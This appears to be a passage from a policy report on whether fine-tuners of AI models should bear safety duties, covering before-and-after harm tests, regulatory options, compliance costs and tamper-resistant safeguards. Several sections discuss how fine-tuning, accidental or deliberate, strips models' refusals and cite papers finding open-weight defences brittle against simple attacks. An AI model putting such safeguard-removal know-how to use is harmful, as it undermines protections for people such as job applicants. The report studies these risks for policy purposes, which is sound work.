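The second row is too weak as evidence to show that Perplexity made the model less safe. With 320 requests, the 4-point rise has a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 12 points, and Microsoft does not give the request-by-request results needed for a paired comparison. The last row shows a difference in the opposite direction, but that result is also doubtful because Microsoft's software could not parse 67 of R1 1776's reasoning texts, compared with 26 of the original's.

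The improvement in Microsoft's own model is much clearer. The drop from 44.1% to 20.9% has an interval of about 16 to 30 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Microsoft had a strong incentive to publish a flattering comparison with its competitor's model, but it used a public benchmark and reported that its own model still fulfilled more than a third of the cybercrime requests.

Microsoft's documentation is the better example for other fine-tuners, mainly because it reports results on the same harmful requests for the original and the fine-tuned version. Buyers can see that the retraining helped and that the model still needs filters. None of the 12 models in the study by Hawkins and colleagues came with such a comparison. Perplexity's card for R1 1776 reports no harm test, so buyers have to assess the model's safety themselves, even though it had 57,030 downloads in one month.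 Perplexity may have run a test and left it off the card.

### Testing inside companies

No published survey or interview study, by independent researchers or vendors, appears to measure how often companies test a model for safety after fine-tuning it. The closest research is about what developers want from documentation. Rao and colleagues worked with 16 developers to find out what a useful risk report would contain. The developers wanted risks ranked by importance and tied to real uses, with steps for reducing them. In a later trial, 50 developers had to argue for adopting a model in a high-risk hiring application. About three quarters preferred the researchers' automatically drafted risk report to an ordinary model card.

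That is evidence that developers would use better information about risk if someone gave it to them, but it doesn't show whether they produce any themselves. Rao and colleagues also designed the report they were testing, so a favourable result is not very surprising.

Counts of public cards cannot fill this gap. Like a bank or a hospital, the recruitment firm would keep its fine-tuned model on its own servers and have no reason to publish a card. Customers of a hosted service usually cannot publish their weights. The public record is therefore least complete for models used to make decisions about people's jobs, money and health.

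Companies may test more than the public record suggests because, unlike hobbyists, they have customers who can ask for results and lawyers who worry about being sued. They may also test less than they should, if they are as unaware of the risk as other fine-tuners. Even a written rule does not guarantee a test, as WizardLM-2 showed.

A survey could help show what fine-tuners test, but a company that has never tested its model has little incentive to admit it, so researchers would need to ask for dated results instead of a yes or no. Even without a survey, OpenAI and Microsoft could publish how many customers' models fail the two companies' automatic tests and how many of those customers then fix the problem. In the EU, the test reports required for high-risk systems from December 2027 should also show authorities what some fine-tuners tested.

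## Whether small fine-tuners can carry safety duties

Few fine-tuners publish safety tests, and most AI laws do not require small fine-tuners to run them. Opponents of changing this often argue that small firms could not afford safety duties and that no regulator could supervise so many fine-tuners. Rough calculations can test both claims, but whether small firms can carry the duties also depends on which ones a government is considering and who else could take them on.

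### Three places to put the duties

According to Williams and colleagues, governments can impose duties on fine-tuners, impose them on upstream developers, or impose no new duties and rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. They can also combine these options.

Under the first option, a fine-tuner might have to register with an authority, update the model card, test the changed model, repair damaged safeguards and report incidents. The best argument for this is that a regulator could act directly against a dangerous modification instead of waiting for the upstream developer, which can do little about weights that others have already downloaded. Opponents answer that compliance costs burden small firms most, so some would leave the market and others would ignore the law because they doubted that anyone would check. If thousands more companies had to write safety cases, there might also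 be too few qualified people to write them well and too few officials to read them properly. Supporters can reply that some duties can be light. Registration and a short record of changes cost little, and a regulator could use them to learn who fine-tunes which models before deciding on anything more demanding.

The second option gives the safety duties to upstream developers. They might have to test how fine-tuning changes their models, vet customers, monitor hosted fine-tuning for prohibited changes, or block any fine-tuning that uses more than, say, 10% of the original training compute. They could also build in a safety margin so that a model stays acceptably safe after the changes people are likely to make. There are few upstream developers, they have money and specialists, and several already do some of this. Vetting, monitoring and blocking are impractical for open weights, though the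 developer could still test before release and tell fine-tuners which changes are risky. A developer that has to answer for other people's changes may also forbid them. If the rules apply only to its main business, it could avoid them by having a subsidiary do the fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues suggest preventing this by holding whoever has economic control responsible.

The third option costs a firm nothing if it harms nobody. Guidance also lets a government try out a requirement before making it law. Governments could help claimants by presuming that a fine-tuner was responsible. The published version of the article by Williams and colleagues also mentions new liability rules for the AI supply chain. The main objection is that courts act slowly and only after an injury, while firms with few resources may ignore guidance. Courts may still consult guidance, but that doesn't help a rejected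 applicant who has no claim under EU product liability law.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and including downstream risks in any regulation of upstream developers. They would add duties for fine-tuners only if modified models turned out to cause enough harm. However, they also say it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm, so a government that waits for such proof could wait a long time even if the harm is common.

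### Choosing which fine-tuners to cover

Regulating every fine-tuner would be excessive, so Williams and colleagues list criteria for selecting some of them. Each has a weakness:

| Criterion | Main weakness | Would it select the recruitment firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of staff or revenue | Poor proxy for risk | Only if the limit were very low |
| Control of the weights | Burdens users of open models and misses hosted fine-tuning | Yes |
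| Cost or compute of the modification | Misses cheap changes, and a firm can stop just below the limit | No |
| Type of data, such as data on weapons | Hard to separate from ordinary science | No |
| Change to the safety features | Does not capture how large the change is | Yes, if the law covers accidental changes |
| Gain in capability | Nobody knows until after the modification | Probably not |
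| Training compute of the original model | Ignores what the fine-tuner did | Depends on the limit |

The amount of compute used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how much a model's capabilities change, as well as its refusals. Williams and colleagues cite research on techniques applied after the original training. Most of these techniques raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

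They therefore combine several criteria in one proposal, which asks:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the fine-tuner has no duties.
2. Did the fine-tuner significantly alter the safeguards, either intentionally or knowingly? If so, it has duties.
3. If not, does it have another reason to believe that its changes created an unacceptable risk? Reasons could include a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

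A fine-tuner with duties would register and explain what it had changed. It would then show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had reduced the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted setting.

This would work well for the fifteen-person security company that fine-tuned a frontier model on records of break-ins. California's law apparently doesn't cover that company because it used little compute, but the third question would probably bring it in. The first question would exclude the recruitment firm if the regime covered only the most advanced models.

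Even if the regime covered the firm's original model, the word "knowingly" would reward firms for not testing, as the disclosure clause in Meta's Llama policy does. A firm that tests its model, finds that refusals have dropped and releases it anyway has knowingly altered a safeguard, while a firm that never tests has not. Changing the standard to "knew or should have known" would remove most of that reward, and courts already apply a similar standard in negligence cases.

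### Generic drugs, aircraft and chemicals

Other industries also have companies that change or build on someone else's product. Williams and colleagues compare three.

A company that makes a generic drug has to show regulators that the drug is equivalent to the original. In the United States, this includes having the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and UK, a company can make minor changes to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval in advance for major ones. Like a generic manufacturer, a fine-tuner could have to show that its model does as well as the original on safety tests. The comparison is imperfect because a generic manufacturer wants to make the same product, whereas a fine-tuner wants a different one. It works if equivalence is required only for behavior that should stay the same, such as refusals.

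Modifying an aircraft is a closer match to fine-tuning. A company that designs new wingtips for someone else's aircraft must test how they affect the whole aircraft to get a supplemental type certificate. Minor changes face lighter requirements, and a fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. An engineer can usually tell in advance whether a change will affect an aircraft's weight, balance or strength, but a fine-tuner cannot predict from the size of a dataset whether the model will still refuse harmful requests. An AI regulator could therefore classify changes as minor or major only after a test.

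EU law requires companies that sell certain ingredients for explosives to check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious transactions. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could vet its customers in the same way. A developer of open weights could ask for a name at the first download, but anyone can copy the files afterwards. A cheaper option comes from EU food law, which requires businesses to be able to identify who supplied them with a product and whom they supplied. A fine-tuner could keep the same record for models, so that an authority investigating an abusive letter could trace the recruitment tool back to its original model.

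### What the duties would cost the recruitment firm

Testing is much cheaper than the rest of compliance. Suppose the firm sends 1,000 prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model, and each prompt and its answer together take about 600 tokens. The test uses 1.2 million tokens, plus another 1.2 million if a separate model reads and scores the results. A person reading the fine-tuned model's 1,000 answers at a minute each would need about 17 hours.

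The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) uses a labour cost of €40 an hour. It also repeats an earlier estimate of about €8,000 for documenting a high-risk system and providing information about it. One price for specialist work comes from BSI, a British certification company, which charges €4,356 a day to assess technical documentation, datasets and models (*Fees for Conformity Assessment*, 2025). The token price, the lawyer's fee and some of the working times below are assumptions.

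| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run and score the prompts | 2.4 million tokens at €10 per million | €24 |
| Write prompts for recruiters and set up the test | 40 hours at €40 | €1,600 |
| Read 1,000 answers | 16.7 hours at €40 | €667 |
| Subtotal for a basic test | | About €2,300 |
| Document the system and inform clients | European Commission estimate | €8,000 |
| Register in the EU database | 2.5 hours at €40 | €100 |
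| Legal advice | 20 hours at €300 | €6,000 |
| Expert testing | 3 days at BSI rates | €13,068 |
| Total | | About €29,500 |

If the firm's turnover is €1.5 million, the basic test costs 0.15% of that and the whole list about 2%. Repeating the test after another round of training would cost about €700, because the firm could reuse the prompts. These figures exclude the cost of repairing a model that fails.

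The AI Act lets the firm assess its own recruitment tool, so it would not have to pay for an outside conformity assessment. If a legislator removed that option, an outside assessment would cost roughly €29,493 based on BSI's price list, or about €25,000 with the 15% discount for small companies. The full price includes a €6,535 application fee, three days on the quality management system at €2,390 a day, three days on the documentation and a first annual fee of €2,720. Three days is the minimum for the documentation and an assumption for the management system. When BSI published the list, it was still seeking the official status it needs to do this work.

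The largest possible cost is the quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control its design, testing and record-keeping. Tech Monitor quotes a study for the Commission that put the combined cost of setting one up and the conformity assessment at €193,000 to €330,050 for one AI product. Upkeep would add €71,400 a year. For the recruitment firm, the initial cost would be 13% to 22% of annual turnover, and the firm might well abandon the product.

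The same article quotes a reply that building such a system from scratch would be "truly exceptional", because most of the companies affected already had one under product safety rules. That may be true of a maker of medical devices, but a twelve-person recruitment software firm has probably never needed such a system and would have to build one from scratch.

Critics have also used the study's figures to overstate the Act's cost. CEPS (2021), the Brussels research institute whose staff worked on the study, objected to a claim that the Act would cost Europe over €30 billion by 2025. The claim applied an upper-bound estimate of 17% extra cost to all AI investment, although the main requirements cover only high-risk systems. A similar figure still appears in the title of The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which also cites a German industry association's estimate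 of €300,000 a year for one company, including more than €200,000 for certification. A company that may assess itself should avoid much of that cost.

The firm's real cost is probably well below these figures, because the AI Act allows small companies a simpler quality management system. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed further relief for smaller companies. Commission staff estimated that about 7,000 more companies would benefit from simplified quality management but did not estimate how much each would save, so quality management is both the firm's largest cost and the least certain one.

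Official estimates can also be too low. Using a survey, the Commission's staff calculated that costs would rise by an average of 34% if companies had no harmonised technical standards to follow. But 40% of the companies gave no estimate, and the average comes to 34% only if they are counted as expecting no increase. Among those that answered, the average is about 57%. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the whole package "overly simplistic and one-sided".

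Ireland's Department of Enterprise says in its *SME Test* (2025) that small companies with high-risk systems would bear costs similar to those of large ones. But on the same form, the department answered "no" when asked whether the Act creates compliance costs for small companies.

Small firms can afford to test a model and tell customers the results. The claim that safety duties are too much for them is much more convincing when the duty is to build a full management system from scratch.

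### How many fine-tuners a regulator would face

*Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. Spending one day a year on each would take more than 10,000 officials working 250 days a year, but the number of repositories is a poor measure of how many companies a regulator would supervise. The total includes original models, compressed copies and abandoned experiments, and one person can upload hundreds. It also leaves out every private model, including the recruitment firm's.

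The Commission's figure of about 7,000 is more useful, although it rests on its staff's guesses that a third of the companies using AI also develop it and that a tenth of those must meet the AI Act's requirements. The figure covers small and medium-sized companies with at least ten employees, only some of which fine-tune. Checking each for one day would take 28 officials across the EU about a year. Thorough examinations would take far more, but the number of companies alone does not make supervision impossible.

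Public derivatives matter too, because people use them heavily. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes 21% of Hugging Face downloads to models fine-tuned on examples, 16% to models given further general training, and 4% to compressed versions. About 7% of downloads went to models that had gone through at least two rounds of changes. A regulator that looked only at original models would miss much of what people download.

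Downloads are also uneven. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models that together had over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026, an average of about 2 million each. The 12 popular fine-tunes that Hawkins and colleagues tested had about 60,000 downloads between them in a month. Neither figure shows how downloads are spread among derivatives alone, but a regulator could find out.

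*The ATOM Report* identifies fine-tunes by the Hugging Face tag that lists their original model, and Laufer and colleagues describe how anyone can retrieve a model's tags, downloads and creation date automatically. A regulator could therefore list all declared derivatives of a Llama model, sort them by downloads and test the top 100. Running 1,000 prompts on each and having people read every answer would cost about €68,000 at the prices above. Uploaders can omit or falsify the tag, so this method would be better at finding careless publishers than dishonest ones.

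### Repositories, cloud services and shared tests

A repository could do much of this work. Hugging Face could require uploaders to name the original model. It could also label derivatives that have no safety test and automatically test any chat model that passes a certain number of downloads. Uploaders would not need any expertise, and Hugging Face is well placed to do this because it can see which models are becoming popular. Williams and colleagues leave open whether governments should regulate repositories.

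A mandatory test could also let one company decide what everyone may publish. Labeling models would be less intrusive than removing them and probably more effective, since people can repost a deleted model elsewhere, as they did with WizardLM-2. No measure on a public repository would affect a firm that downloads an original model and keeps its fine-tuned version private.

Cloud companies that run hosted fine-tuning can test the resulting model, and OpenAI and Microsoft already do. A cloud company that only rents out computers sees much less of what its customers do. The recruitment firm's training took about 2.9 × 10^18 operations, which a chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about two hours, so the job would look like thousands of others. Identity checks on customers who rent thousands of chips could help with large training runs but would not cover a job this small.

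Shared tests would reduce the costs that fall disproportionately on small firms. In the example, €1,600 of the €2,300 goes to writing recruiter prompts and setting up the test. If a trade association spent €20,000 on a better set of prompts and 200 firms used it, each would pay €100. The association would have to keep some prompts private, because firms could otherwise train their models on the prompts and pass the test without making the models safer.

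### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

If refusals survived fine-tuning, small firms would have much less to test and repair. Researchers have tried to achieve this in two main ways.

One option is to train the model so that later training cannot easily undo its safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that leading defences of this kind remain brittle. According to *TamperBench* (2026), studies in this field differ so much in their attacks and measurements that their results are hard to compare. The paper introduces a common set of tests and applies it to 21 open-weight models.

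The other approach is to remove dangerous material before the original training, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The resulting models appeared to withstand a larger amount of deliberate fine-tuning than earlier studies had tried, though the researchers caution that such comparisons are rough because the models, data and training settings differ. This is still the more promising result, plausibly because removing a refusal takes little training if the model already has the knowledge, while teaching it a missing subject takes more.

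Filtering the training data would do little for the recruitment firm. A developer can remove papers on dangerous viruses, but a model can write a discriminatory ranking using ordinary knowledge that the developer cannot remove, such as the fact that some applicants are older than others. Only training the model to refuse, or filtering its inputs or outputs, prevents this.

Most of this evidence concerns people who attack a model on purpose. An honest firm only needs a safeguard that survives harmless training on letters, and one that fails against a determined attacker might still do that. *TamperBench* tests both kinds of change, and upstream developers could publish both results, but few publish either. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tests of what happens after tampering.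 Its authors knew of only one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with a published test of deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. A duty to run and publish such tests would change what most upstream developers report, and fine-tuners would learn which models are least likely to lose their refusals.

### The dispute over new duties

Advocates of open models can point out that verified cases of harm from modified models are rare, as Williams and colleagues concede. Complying with new duties would definitely cost money, and the harm they are meant to prevent might not occur. The cost would fall on people who adapt models to small languages, rare diseases or local law, work that upstream developers often lack the staff or knowledge to do. Some of these people also make models safer, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek R1. If compliance made these people stop, customers would depend more on a few large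 companies.

They can also argue that the law should regulate how people use a model. Rejecting an applicant because of her age is unlawful whether the employer used a fine-tuned model, an unchanged one or a spreadsheet. A company can get biased rankings from an unchanged model with written instructions alone, so a rule on fine-tuning would not cover that company but would burden a careful competitor that had trained its own version.

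Their third argument is that someone who removes a model's refusals to get help with a crime will not register or submit test results, so the duties would bind mainly honest firms. Duties on upstream developers could be worse if they led those developers to stop releasing weights, as critics of California's SB 1047 predicted.

Supporters of new duties reply that harm looks rare partly because nobody measures it. A rejected job applicant seldom learns why she was rejected, let alone that fine-tuning played a part. Discrimination laws help her only if she can discover the discrimination, and a required test could reveal it before any employer used the tool. Small firms can also cause widespread harm, because their software can affect millions of people, as Ireland's Department of Enterprise notes.

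They can also use the argument about honest firms to support a duty. Firms whose models lose refusals by accident are honest and unaware of the problem, and such firms are the most likely to obey a rule. A common duty would protect a firm that pays for testing from being undercut by one that does not.

The advocates argue persuasively that the cost of certification and management systems could end a small product, and that a testing duty would not stop deliberate misuse. Their argument is weaker against a duty to compare the model before and after fine-tuning and tell customers the result, which would cost the recruitment firm about €2,300. A legislator could exempt most hobbyists by limiting that duty to models used in decisions about people's work, health or money, and to public models with many downloads. Unless the rule also covered the finished tool, it would still miss a company that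 gets the same biased rankings from instructions alone.
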